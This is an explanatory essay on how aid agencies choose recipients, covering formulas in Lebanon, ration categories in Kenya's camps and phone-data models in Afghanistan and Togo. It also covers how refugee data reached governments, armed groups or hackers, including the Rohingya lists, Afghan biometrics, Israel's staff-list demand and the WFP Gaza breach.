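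Lack of money excluded more people than the model's errors did. According to the researchers, about 110,000 refugee families were below the $87 line, while UNHCR's and WFP's main cash grants together reached about 56,000. Even a perfect formula would have left nearly half of the eligible families without those grants, though some of them received food aid instead. The researchers also found that the error rate rises as a programme shrinks, because the agency must pick a smaller group from families with very similar scores.

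### Choosing a different rule

In 2021 the agencies tested whether a different definition of poverty would serve refugees better. They first gave each of Lebanon's 26 districts a quota of aid, then used the proxy means test to choose which households received it. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned roughly 300,000 refugee households to one of four ways of setting the quotas: by each district's share of households that had low spending, that skipped meals or ate smaller ones, that had a poor diet, or that were deprived in several respects at once.

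Some districts' quotas depended heavily on which definition was used. Zahle, a farming district in the Bekaa Valley, had 15.6% of the refugees with low spending but only 4.9% of those cutting back on food, since many lived in informal settlements where rent was low and food was close by. Its quota was therefore about three times larger under the spending rule than under the food rule. Across the country, the choice of rule changed how much aid about 35% of households received.

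The choice of rule made almost no difference to average poverty a year later. Extra cash helped the families who got it, but each rule passed over others who would have gained about as much. The exception was schooling. Among households whose aid depended on the rule, children were nine percentage points more likely to be out of school when quotas followed food insecurity than when they followed low spending. Focus groups suggested a reason that the agencies could not have learned from any survey in the spring of 2021. Petrol subsidies had ended that year, and parents in remote areas used the cash to pay for the journey to school. In the cities, the obstacles were full classrooms and missing documents, which cash did not solve.

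More than half of the refugees surveyed were dissatisfied with how the agencies chose recipients, and about 40% thought the selection was unfair. These shares differed little between the rules. Refugees' opinions depended mostly on what they had received. An extra million Lebanese pounds a month, about $66, lowered the share dissatisfied by 41 percentage points. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to judge a formula's accuracy.

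### Four methods for the same cut

Baliki and colleagues' evaluation covered Lebanese citizens and ran from January 2024 to February 2025. After Lebanon's economy collapsed, the World Food Programme (WFP) gave monthly food parcels to more than 5% of the population. In January 2024 a shortage of money forced WFP to reduce one set of recipients from 58,501 households to 25,160. It randomly divided the 58,501 households into four groups and used a different method in each to select the neediest 43%.

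Three of the methods were proxy means tests. One predicted spending, one diet, and one a combination of both with a measure of how families cope with shortages. The fourth was a points system. The evaluators asked 28 aid workers and researchers to name their top ten signs of need and turned the votes into weights. A household gained 27 points for having no income and 23.4 for being headed by a single, widowed or divorced person. It lost 27 points for owning a car and 14 for owning a washing machine.

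The evaluators then worked out which households each of the four methods would have kept. All four methods would have kept the same 13% of households and dropped the same 26%. For the remaining 61%, whether a family went on receiving food depended on which method it had drawn. Women headed 53% of the households that the points system selected, compared with 25 to 32% of those that the formulas selected.

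Baliki and colleagues conclude that the formulas were more precise than the points system. Of the households that the points system dropped, 38% were in the poorer half of the group by belongings, compared with 30% under the formulas. The households dropped by the points system were also more worried than those it kept, while those dropped by the formula that predicted spending were less worried than those it kept. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because nobody had measured spending for all 58,501 households and the evaluators could not calculate true error rates for them. They also acknowledge that the points system may have picked families who benefited more from the parcels. Average diet, mental health and debt across each group, including those who lost aid, hardly differed by method.

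Six months after losing their parcels, families cut from the programme were spending about $13 more a month on food, much of it on credit. That replaced only about 40% of a parcel's value, so they ate fewer pulses. The worst-off families were the least able to make up the loss. Trust in aid agencies dropped sharply among the families cut and had not recovered a year later. These estimates probably understate the lasting damage, because war with Israel escalated in the autumn of 2024 and WFP gave emergency cash to about three quarters of the households it had dropped. A randomly chosen group of 960 households received six months' extra aid and six months' warning, but they were no better off than the rest once their parcels stopped, presumably because they had nothing to save.

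About 52% of the dropped households appealed. WFP had reversed fewer than 1% of the challenged decisions by June 2024 and reversed another 2% later. The best published error rates for such formulas are around 25 to 30%, so it is hard to believe that about 97% of the challenged decisions were right. Either the review caught few of the mistakes or there was no money to correct them. An appeal is weak evidence of a mistake, though, because half the households that all four methods would have dropped also appealed, compared with 62% of those that the other three methods would all have kept.

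That pattern is the main reason the evaluators recommend combining methods and giving priority to households that several of them select. WFP has already piloted this in Lebanon. It seems sensible where the data exist, since a family that looks poor on several measures is less likely to have been selected by mistake. But combining methods does not increase the budget, and GPPi's evaluation of WFP's work worldwide from 2019 to 2025 found that how staff carry out a method often matters more than which method they choose. Outdated data, weak local partners and poor communication all produced errors.

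For refugees, the agencies still used a formula in 2026. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026) describes a round of cash aid from June to August that selected families using "a mathematical formula" along with two other criteria, living in an area badly hit by the recent war and facing a high risk of abuse or other harm. Refugees learned the results on 18 June. Unlike in earlier years, families had no separate appeal process. WFP explained that the cycle was short, that it had already spent everything on the largest possible number of families, and that it would consider eligible families left out if more money came. This explains why a family just below the cut-off could not be added, but it does not help a family that ranked too low because its record was wrong.

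### Kakuma and Dadaab

Refugees in Kenya's camps used to receive rations according to family size, whatever their circumstances. In 2025 UNHCR and WFP replaced this with "differentiated assistance", which sorts households into four categories, and in August WFP began distributing food accordingly. allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, by researchers who have worked in Kakuma for nine years, sets out what each category received there:

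| Category | Whom it covers | Monthly food aid per person from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those judged most vulnerable, such as single mothers, new arrivals and people with disabilities | 40% of a full ration, about $8 |
| 2 | Those judged less vulnerable but without a reliable income | 20% of a full ration, about $4 |
| 3 | Those judged partly able to support themselves | None at first; later in 2025, $4 in cash |
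| 4 | Those judged able to support themselves | None |

In a country brief for August, WFP (2025) reported feeding 512,887 people in Dadaab, Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement, or 69% of the population there. That leaves about 230,000 people who got no general food ration.

The agencies' main reason was a shortage of money. WFP's work in Kenya needed about $266 million in 2025, and donors had provided $137 million. Equal rations had also been failing to protect people. *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death* (Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno, 2025) reports that rations in Kakuma fell to historic lows after the United States stopped funding WFP, and that thousands of children became malnourished and some died. In July 2025 the ration was 32% of the minimum food basket. The agencies also wanted to encourage refugees to support themselves, in line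 with a Kenyan government plan to turn the camps into ordinary towns.

Refugees in Kakuma had little chance to support themselves. Joljol Yahya, a researcher who has lived there as a refugee for more than a decade, points out that the area gets too little rain for farming and that aid organisations pay refugees less than Kenyans for the same work. Most shops depended on customers who spent WFP's cash transfers. One shopkeeper, whose shop had closed by the time of the interview, told the allAfrica researchers that the transfers had accounted for about 90% of sales. A household that lived off a shop in June could therefore lose its income because of the same reform that had classed it as self-reliant.

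Nobody has published a misclassification rate for the camps, so the evidence on mistakes comes from interviews. The researchers spoke to a single mother of young children, with no job or outside support, whom the agencies had put in Category 3. They found no one in any category who supported the system, and they judged mistakes to be widespread. People who have just lost their food have reason to dispute the list, and even among Lebanese households that every method rejected, half appealed. But by the agencies' own description, a jobless single mother belongs in Category 1, so they misclassified this woman if she described her situation accurately.

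The agencies created a Joint Recourse Mechanism for complaints, and WFP planned an extra distribution in September for households it had moved to a higher category, so some appeals succeeded. Yahya, whose own household was affected, writes that in practice there was no structured and accessible way to appeal and that he found it hard to file a complaint. Both accounts can be true, because a complaint system can correct the cases that reach it while many people never manage to use it. A published count of appeals received and upheld would give an idea of how many people that might be.

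Protests began before the first distribution under the new system. On 28 July a demonstration in Kalobeyei turned violent. According to Yahya, protesters burned down a food distribution centre, and the authorities imposed a curfew that lasted weeks. The allAfrica researchers report that police killed at least two people. They also report that neighbours had long shared food and shopkeepers had sold it on credit, but that families now had less to share, and a family that helped someone could reveal that it was in a category receiving more food. Yahya reports thefts and attacks by people the system had cut off.

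### Phone records

Even a short survey may be impossible during a war. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of poverty in existing data, and mobile phone records are the most studied source. An operator's logs record how often a person calls, how many contacts they have, when they top up their credit and which masts their phone uses. Researchers can turn these into hundreds of indicators and train a model to identify those that correlate with poverty.

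*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) tests whether phone records alone could have identified the same households as an anti-poverty programme that ran in northern Afghanistan before the Taliban returned to power. The programme had found the very poorest households by asking villagers to rank their neighbours and sending staff to check. Phone records identified these households nearly as well as survey measures of spending or belongings, and combining phone records with a survey worked better than using either alone.

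The result is encouraging for an agency that cannot send interviewers, but it applies only to households whose phones the researchers could match to the records. Many of the poorest people have no phone, and women in Afghanistan are much less likely than men to own one. A programme that relied on phone data would exclude people without phones before scoring anyone, and its error rate would not reflect their exclusion unless somebody went to look for them.

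Togo used a similar method to send emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, estimated that it cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with the government's options for choosing recipients by area. Exclusion errors would have been 9 to 35% higher than with a complete national register of households, which Togo did not have. Phone data therefore look like a reasonable stopgap when an agency has nothing better, but they are a poor replacement for a good survey.

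These models are also harder to question than a proxy means test. A woman can point out that the agency has recorded six rooms when she has two, but she cannot easily dispute a score based on her calling habits. She also might not want an aid agency to have that data. Consent is again difficult, because people who need the money cannot easily refuse access to their phone records.

### Should people know the formula?

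Agencies rarely tell families how the formula scored them. WFP's page for refugees about the 2026 cycle describes the formula in one sentence. The usual defence is that people would cheat, for example by hiding a washing machine if they knew it counted 14 points against them.

There is some evidence that people manipulate these formulas, but it is limited. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a suspiciously large number of Colombian households began scoring just inside the eligibility line for aid around the time the government released the scoring method to local officials. *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Indonesia in which the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in some provinces. Households there reported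 fewer televisions in a later survey, but the effect faded, and television sales did not change.

I draw a narrower lesson from this than agencies do. The serious manipulation in Colombia involved officials who controlled the records, and keeping the formula from families does little to stop those officials.

In Lebanon, the agencies let only a few staff see the refugees' scores, and researchers found no sign of manipulation around the cut-off. The agencies also refitted the model every year, so a family that learned last year's weights could not be sure they still applied.

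An agency could therefore publish which traits count, how often the formula errs, and, once a cycle is over, the exact weights. It could also show each family the facts it holds about them, so that they can correct the number of children or add a missing disability. Neither step carries much risk of helping people cheat in the next round.

The annex to the WFP evaluation lists all the weights in the points system. A household lost 11 points for a microwave but only one for a laptop. It lost five if its main income came from unskilled regular work but only two if it came from skilled regular work, which seems backwards. These oddities arose because the evaluators added up the experts' votes, so a criterion that few experts listed got a small weight. Publishing the weights lets a reader spot the problem in minutes, but the annex came out more than two years after the system had decided who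 kept their parcels.

Some aid workers would rather drop the statistics and use a few simple criteria, such as whether a household is headed by a widow or includes a disabled person, so that families and neighbours can check whether the agency applied them correctly. The evaluation's accuracy results count against this approach, and 56% of the households that the points system dropped appealed, compared with 50% under the formula that predicted spending. But the evaluation did not test openness. Every dropped household received the same text message, which did not say how WFP had chosen, so the appeals don't show whether families would accept a rule they could see. The points system also used 55 items, far more than the few criteria these aid workers prefer. Simple criteria might lose some accuracy and gain much more trust, but no study described here measured that trade-off.

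Others would stop selecting recipients altogether. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," a single mother in Kakuma told the allAfrica researchers. The researchers agree, arguing that nearly everyone in the camp is poor and people share what they have. Giving a ration to a slightly better-off family wastes little, while wrongly cutting off a poor one can be fatal. Selecting recipients also costs money that could buy food.

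When almost everyone is poor, a formula can do only slightly better than a lottery. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 households are poor and the agency has 690 places, about the share that WFP fed in August 2025. A lottery would miss 31% of the poor households, and a perfect formula would miss 27%. Surveying, scoring and appeals could therefore reduce the share missed by at most about four percentage points. With either method, the agency could report an inclusion error (the share of recipients who are not poor) of 5% or less.

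The argument against equal rations is that some poor people are poorer than others, and that a ration can be too small to keep anyone healthy. GPPi found that WFP has often spread its aid too thinly by cutting rations instead of the number of recipients. Had WFP shared its August food equally among all the refugees in the Kenyan camps, each would have received between 14% and 28% of the minimum basket, depending on how many people were in each category. A disabled person with no family might not survive on that, while it might make little difference to a household with a wage.

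How much people's circumstances differ matters more than how sophisticated the formula is. Syrian refugees in Lebanon lived in cities, on farms and in tents, with very different incomes, and a formula targeted cash far better than random selection would have. In Kakuma, the differences were smaller, and a family wrongly excluded lost its entire food ration. Giving everyone a small ration, and more to those in obvious need, would have limited that loss. WFP moved partway towards this when it gave Category 3 households $4 a month.

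## What happens when aid data reaches governments, armed groups or hackers?

An aid agency has to build a register of names, relatives, addresses and phone numbers before it can check fingerprints or score households. That register can be just as useful to an army, a border force or a fraudster. Kenya's government, for example, used refugee records to refuse identity cards to its own citizens.

Function creep is hard to prevent because the details that make a register useful for aid also make it useful for other purposes. An agency records where a displaced family is sleeping so that it can bring food there, but someone hunting the family could use the same record to find them. Agencies can collect less data, delete it sooner, or sign agreements that limit how others use it. But an agreement binds only the parties that signed it, and in a country at war the government that signed may lose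 power.

In the best-documented cases, data changed hands because an agency shared it, a collapsing state left it behind, a controlling power demanded it, or someone stole it.

### Shared by agreement: the Rohingya registration

Bangladesh began registering the Rohingya itself in 2017, soon after most of them arrived from Myanmar. That November the two governments agreed on a procedure for sending refugees back. It required Bangladesh to submit details its first registration had not collected, such as each family's exact place of origin. In January 2018 UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh, and in June they began registering everyone again. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs and asked about family, home village and relatives abroad. In return, refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they need for food, health care and other services. By the end of 2023,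 971,904 people had cards, according to *The ejajot of Rohingya refugees in the age of digital humanitarianism* (Hossain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024).

The register therefore served both to identify people for aid and to give Bangladesh evidence to show Myanmar that they came from there. UNHCR had a serious reason to support the second purpose, since Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, few of them have papers, and a record of where they lived could one day help them go home.

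Human Rights Watch found in 2021 that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data attached, since 2018. Myanmar approved about 42,000 people, or 5%, for return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 their names and data came from non-digital copies of its records, including images of thumbprints. Someone with a scanner and matching software could probably produce biometric templates from these images.

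Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. Twenty-three said staff had told them to register for the card to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of them looked at his receipt on the way home and found the box for sharing with Myanmar marked "yes", although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps.

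UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said staff asked each family two separate questions, one about sharing data with aid partners in Bangladesh and one about sharing it with Myanmar. It said they also explained that the card did not depend on the second answer, confirmed consent twice and took a signature. The refugees remembered an officer typing their answers into a computer, but no form to sign. UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation would have helped in some cases.

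Interviews with 24 people cannot establish how often staff skipped the question. The interviewees were also not typical, since 21 of them were on Myanmar's approved lists, compared with 5% of everyone whose name Myanmar received. But Myanmar had no way of knowing what a UNHCR officer had said to each person, so this imbalance does not by itself explain why 23 interviewees remembered the same omission.

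UNHCR's public statements from 2018 also make the refugees' version easier to believe. In September, a UNHCR registration officer told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the card had no connection with repatriation. The officer also said Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar about people's identities and home villages. Listeners could have learned from this that Myanmar would receive some information, but not that it would include photographs and thumbprints or that Myanmar would use it to decide who could return.

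UNHCR should have caught the problem under its own rules. Its policy calls for a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, before staff agree to a transfer like this one. UNHCR said it had carried out several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" one. Under its handbook on voluntary repatriation, staff must never link registration directly with signing up for return. UNHCR answered that this rule covers registering people to go home, not checking whether they are eligible to go. No outside body had the authority to decide whether that reading was right.

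The agreement with Bangladesh is still confidential. According to a UNHCR update that Hossain and colleagues cite, Bangladesh needed UNHCR's approval before passing data to anyone else. UNHCR has defended the transfers, so Bangladesh does not seem to have made them without its knowledge. UNHCR apparently had a veto and did not use it, perhaps because it saw no reason to.

By mid-2021 Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps back to Myanmar, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to anyone from the data sharing. But some refugees had come close to being sent back. An aid worker described to Human Rights Watch watching camp leaders try and fail to put the first group approved for return on buses in November 2018. One refugee discovered that he was on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group, and he feared that his approval was a trap. In February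 2021 the Myanmar army, which had driven the Rohingya out, seized power and gained control of the government's records. Any promises the previous government had made to Bangladesh about the data then offered little protection.

### Can consent be free when food depends on it?

UNHCR's 2020 guidance requires that people be able to refuse consent without suffering for it. The question about Myanmar, asked in 2018, formally met this requirement, because people got the card whichever answer they gave. But people can refuse freely only if they know this and believe it. The one interviewee who remembered being asked about Myanmar said yes because he thought he would lose the card if he said no.

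Hossain and colleagues held seven focus groups with refugees and local aid workers, and six refugee volunteers interviewed twelve more refugees. Many of the refugees had never heard the words "informed consent" but recognised the idea as *ejajot*, the permission you give someone when you trust them to treat your information properly. None felt that anyone had obtained their *ejajot*. Some remembered hearing that registration would speed up repatriation, unlike most of those who spoke to Human Rights Watch. Many also alleged that officials had warned people who hesitated to register that they would lose rations, work in the camps or the chance to go home.

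The researchers were not sure how much to make of this. They thought refugees seemed to value *ejajot* but did not find its absence a pressing concern, and they asked whether anyone could have obtained individual consent from hundreds of thousands of people who had just fled for their lives. They also noted that the card gives many refugees a sense of identity. Their doubt about whether consent was feasible is reasonable for the first emergency registration in 2017. It is less convincing for the joint exercise, which began about ten months after the main exodus, because UNHCR says its staff sat down with each family and asked for consent.

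A more practical way to judge whether consent was free is to look at what happened to the people who refused. On the question about Myanmar, UNHCR said the vast majority agreed but did not say how many refused. Rohingya had protested in the camps in late 2018, partly over this issue. If almost nobody then ticked "no", most likely people did not understand the question or were afraid to answer honestly. UNHCR could settle much of this by publishing the number of refusals.

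In 2025, 300 to 400 Rohingya families in two of the older camps in Bangladesh refused to give fingerprints and iris scans, which UNHCR and the government were requiring from everyone aged five and over. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* reports that they lost their food rations and cooking fuel. In a March letter, a UNHCR official confirmed that the agency could give no humanitarian assistance to people who had not registered biometrically. UNHCR said the families could still use clinics, but a representative of the families said clinics had turned people away for showing old documents. The families worried that their data could reach Myanmar, and they objected that the new cards would not call them Rohingya.

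They held a sit-in, sent registered letters to two Bangladeshi officials and to UNHCR, and complained to four UN special rapporteurs. These are independent experts who can question an agency but cannot give it orders.

UNHCR defended the rule by saying that biometrics prevent fraud, make aid distribution more efficient and keep donors' confidence while the Rohingya response is short of money. These may be good reasons to collect fingerprints, but they have nothing to do with consent. They are arguments that the scans are necessary, and the agency should defend the rule on that basis. That argument looks weak for these families. Many of them had lived in the camps since the early 1990s and held older documents, and staff could have checked a few hundred families by hand. Under the Red Cross's policy, nobody loses help for refusing a scan, so these families would have kept their food aid.

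Dropping the language of consent would make clear that the agency, not the hungry person, made the decision and must answer for it. But necessity justifies using only the data needed to help people. An agency needs some record of who a family is to feed them, but it does not need to give Myanmar their thumbprints, so that transfer required a real choice. Human Rights Watch recommended keeping data collection for return entirely separate from aid registration, with a barrier between the databases, and letting people withdraw later. Separation would help a good deal. Withdrawal can stop the next transfer but cannot retrieve a list that Myanmar already has.

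### Left behind: Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they took over, without anyone's agreement, the ministries and courts where the fallen government had kept its computers, as well as equipment that American forces had used. Most of these systems were not aid registers in the strict sense, but foreign donors had paid for several of them as part of building an Afghan state, and they held the same kinds of data.

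Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from 2022, examines six systems. The evidence that the Taliban could get into them varies a great deal:

| System | What it holds | Evidence of Taliban access by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, ethnicity, religion, tribe, profession | The Taliban control the ministries; one commander boasted of searching national systems |
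| US military database (ABIS) | Records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Some handheld devices captured, with part of the data on them |
| Afghan security biometrics (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Biometrics, addresses, relatives, names of character witnesses | Contradictory accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details on intelligence staff | One former official said the Taliban had seized equipment; unconfirmed |
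| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | Six judges believed so, on indirect evidence |

The army and police payroll would be the most dangerous of these in Taliban hands. A UN staff member reasoned that the Taliban must have it, because they were now the government and the data belonged to the government. But a former government adviser had heard from technology officers at the two ministries and a senior employee of the contractor that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country. The adviser's account is second-hand and far from proved, but it is more credible than the UN staff member's inference because it comes from people who ran the system.

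The loss of the handheld devices that American troops used to scan irises and fingerprints in the field is clearer. The Intercept reported in August 2021, citing current and former US military personnel, that the Taliban had seized some. Two American officers told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency an Afghan worked for. A former special operations official thought the Taliban might need help from Pakistan's intelligence service to extract the data. An American soldier worried that a defector who knew how to use a device could carry it from door to door.

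The best evidence that the Taliban have used such equipment comes from a former military commander whom they held for 12 days in November 2021. They scanned his irises and took his fingerprints with a device he recognised from his own training. He said they threatened to kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they let him go.

Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the failed match could mean somebody had kept the data out of Taliban hands. That fits the adviser's account, because a commander should have been in the armed forces' own database. But the device may have held profiles from another district, or it may have failed to recognise him. One search isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, though it does show that the Taliban were attempting biometric searches.

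Other reports are weaker. A judge known for her work against domestic violence said that Taliban members went to her mother's house, whose address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's system, but neighbours could also have given them the address. Members of a Telegram group for judges reported that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge who was renewing a passport in Bamiyan, but nobody confirmed it. The former commander saw fighters at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs of soldiers and police, but those lists could have come from many sources.

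The Taliban hunted former officials. Human Rights Watch documented 47 former members of the security forces whom they killed or forcibly disappeared between mid-August and the end of October 2021. Its research does not firmly trace any of these cases to a database. An armed group with informants in every district can find people without one. Databases matter more when someone has moved to a city where nobody knows them, because their fingerprints can identify them even if they use a false name.

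Welton Chang, a former US Army intelligence officer then working for Human Rights First, told The Intercept he doubted that anyone had considered what would happen if the devices fell into the wrong hands, but many Afghans had. A deputy commander gave his profession as farmer when he applied for the national identity card because he expected the Taliban to get the records one day. Five of the six judges in the Human Rights Watch research had also hidden theirs when they signed up. In 2015 President Ashraf Ghani ordered a technical review of the identity card system, which found problems with data security.

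Access can also depend on the people who maintain a system. According to someone familiar with one of the systems, the Taliban detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it to force the company to keep it running, but the company refused. Human Rights Watch asked the United States, the EU, the World Bank and several contractors what they had done to protect the data and warn the people in it. Only one company replied, and its reply was not for publication. After years of donor funding, there was still no arrangement for an Afghan judge in hiding to find out whether the Taliban had the judge's address.

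### Demanded by a controlling power: Israel and the staff lists

Israel controls all access to Gaza and the West Bank, so an aid group that loses Israel's cooperation cannot bring in supplies or foreign staff. In March 2025 Israel introduced a procedure that required international aid groups working there to re-register and hand over their employees' personal details. Adalah's *Palestinian NGOs in Israel*, a joint statement by Palestinian rights groups opposed to the procedure, points out that the procedure also lets officials refuse a group for "delegitimising" Israel, supporting international legal action or calling for a boycott.

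On 30 December 2025 Israeli authorities told organisations including Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), Oxfam, the Norwegian Refugee Council and CARE that their registrations had expired. They would have to stop work unless they supplied lists of their Palestinian staff within 60 days. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 37 organisations facing a ban from 1 March for refusing. After months of unsuccessful talks, MSF announced that it would not share a list of its Palestinian or international staff.

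MSF and 18 other petitioners went to Israel's Supreme Court, which froze the ban on 27 February while it considered the case. Dawn's *Israel defying court ruling on Gaza aid access, says NGO* (2026) describes foreign aid groups still struggling to work in April. On 19 May the court rejected the petitions and gave the groups 30 days to comply or stop operating. The government announced the ruling the next day.

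The defence ministry body that handles civilian affairs in the territories said the procedure was meant to stop Hamas from using aid groups as cover. The judges accepted that security screening was a core power of the state and called the requirement limited and proportionate. JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel’s aid organization vetting system* quotes them as holding that screening "cannot be replaced by self-assessments". This argument has some force, because a charity can check a nurse's references but has no intelligence files and may not know that the nurse's brother commands a rocket unit.

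The organisations objected to giving Israel the list because it is a party to the war, the war has killed 15 MSF employees in Gaza, and no independent body could check that the army used the names only for screening. Palestinian staff would bear the risk, and like the Rohingya they would find it hard to refuse, since Gaza has few other jobs. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches* also argues that the Palestinian Authority's registration is the lawful basis for the organisations' presence, and that an occupying power has a duty to facilitate relief. Adalah and its fellow signatories complain that the court accepted the state's security claims without publicly presented evidence.

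Israel could in principle screen a charity's staff without receiving the full staff list. Cryptographic methods let two aid agencies find the names their lists share without revealing the rest, and the same methods could compare a charity's payroll with a watch list, so that Israel would learn only the matches. Someone independent would still have to check the watch list, because a name could be on it for a poor reason. After the ruling, Israel also has little incentive to accept less than the full staff list.

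The ruling did not close the organisations immediately. Their lawyer, Yotam Ben-Hillel, argued that Israel cannot lawfully shut down groups registered with the Palestinian authorities, according to Al Arabiya English's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban* (2026). But without Israeli registration they cannot coordinate the entry of goods or foreign staff. In May, MSF was still working in Gaza with local employees and the medicine it had saved, and its head of mission asked how it would resupply. In September, the German aid group medico international was still describing the bureaucratic obstacles in *„Unsere Handlungsfähigkeit ist drastisch eingeschränkt“* ("Our ability to act is drastically restricted").

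Refusing to hand over the lists at least kept them out of a combatant's hands. The organisations could refuse because they had other countries to work in and lawyers to argue for them, but patients in Gaza, whom nobody had consulted, suffered much of the resulting harm.

### Stolen: the Gaza food register

Five days before the ruling, someone broke into a much larger collection of Palestinian data. People in Gaza had been signing up for food and cash through WFP's Self-Registration Application. WFP says on its innovation website that self-registration by phone is a quick replacement for slow in-person procedures and puts users in control of their data.

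Users had to supply much of the data. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked*, a joint statement by digital rights groups and academics, lists names, birth dates, phone numbers, family members' identity numbers, pregnancies and disabilities, as well as where the family was staying, how many times it had moved since October 2023 and when it last moved. WFP urged people to update their entries whenever they were displaced. More than two million people, almost the entire population, had registered.

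The break-in happened on 14 May 2026. WFP told The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that covers aid, that the break-in had exposed the data of about 600,000 households. At three or four people each, those households would include nearly everyone registered. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the intruders accessed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and location details such as neighbourhoods. WFP did not mention health information in its description.

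Registered families heard about the breach 17 days later, on 31 May, through a message on Telegram. Under EU law, an organisation has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach and must tell the people at risk "without undue delay". Critics who compare the 17 days with the 72 hours, which is widely treated as the standard for reporting a breach, are therefore slightly off. WFP had no regulator to tell. Still, 17 days is a long time for families not to know that a stranger may have their phone number and neighbourhood.

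A whistleblower's account, which The New Humanitarian published and Access Now summarises, is more damaging. An independent expert reportedly warned WFP of weaknesses in the system two days before the breach. Staff passed the warning to headquarters on the day of the breach and then heard that the problem was fixed. The intrusion went unnoticed for another day or two, and by 31 May WFP had reportedly not assessed the risk to people in Gaza. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, attributes the warning to WFP's own staff instead. Both versions could be true if the expert told the staff, but an independent investigation would have to establish that. WFP's internal auditors had criticised its handling of recipients' data as early as 2017.

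WFP has not publicly identified the attackers or explained how they got in. It said it knew of no misuse of the data, but that is not very reassuring. A thief who wanted to find people would have no reason to announce it, and WFP could hardly trace a phone call or an air strike back to its database.

The danger depends on who has the data, and no public evidence links the attack to any government. Israel already controls the registry that assigns Palestinians their identity numbers, so its army would learn little from those. It might learn more from the current phone number and neighbourhood of a family that has moved six times. With just an identity number and a phone number, a fraudster could pose as WFP and ask for a "registration fee".

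The closest precedent is the attack on the Red Cross, whose servers held records of missing people and the relatives looking for them. The ICRC discovered it in January 2022 and disclosed much more about it:

| | Red Cross, 2022 | WFP in Gaza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | More than 515,000 people | About 600,000 households |
| From break-in to discovery | About 70 days | One or two days, by the whistleblower's account |
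| From discovery to public notice | About one day | A little over two weeks |
| How the attackers got in | A known software flaw that the ICRC had not yet fixed | Not disclosed |

The ICRC took far longer than WFP to notice its breach but told people far sooner. It published a detailed explanation within a month, an example WFP should have been able to learn from. No law required the ICRC to do this, which suggests that immunity does not prevent openness.

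In June, WFP's acting head told its governing board that the attack had partly prompted a trip to Jerusalem and was being managed by WFP "as well as it can be". The speech, *Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director* (Skau, 2026), also listed greater use of AI among WFP's four management priorities for the year and reported that WFP had cut its workforce by about 5,500 since 2023. Whether the cuts weakened WFP's security is unknown.

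Access Now and its co-signatories had asked WFP to keep the app closed until it had completed a full risk assessment. By 29 July WFP had switched it back on, with questions about the attack still open (Loy 2026, *WFP restarts Gaza aid registration app, but cyber-attack questions linger*). WFP had a strong reason to hurry because it was feeding about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month. Families had to enter their details again or risk going without food, the same choice they had faced before the breach.

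### Whoever holds the territory or the servers

In northern Yemen, the Houthis may now have both kinds of control. WFP and the Houthis argued for much of 2019 over who would hold recipients' biometrics. In June 2026 Skau told the board that 38 staff were in detention in Yemen, and that in the north others had occupied WFP's offices and seized its assets. Skau did not say whether those assets included computers with recipients' records. If they did, the Houthis no longer need WFP's agreement to hold that data.

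Technical measures protect against only some of these routes. Soldiers who storm an office cannot seize servers abroad, and if the former adviser is right, moving servers out of Kabul kept the Afghan payroll from the Taliban. But hackers can attack a server in any country, and Afghans had no more say over their data once Americans held it. Smart cards and split templates leave fewer biometrics for a raider to take, although the agency usually still keeps a list of names.

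None of this would have kept the Rohingya lists from Myanmar, because UNHCR, which held the data, had agreed to share it. UNHCR can work in the camps only as long as Bangladesh allows it. Any host state with this power has influence over an agency's data, even on servers the state cannot access, so the agency cannot honestly promise refugees that it will always refuse its host. MSF was able to refuse in Gaza, but doing so put its whole operation at risk.

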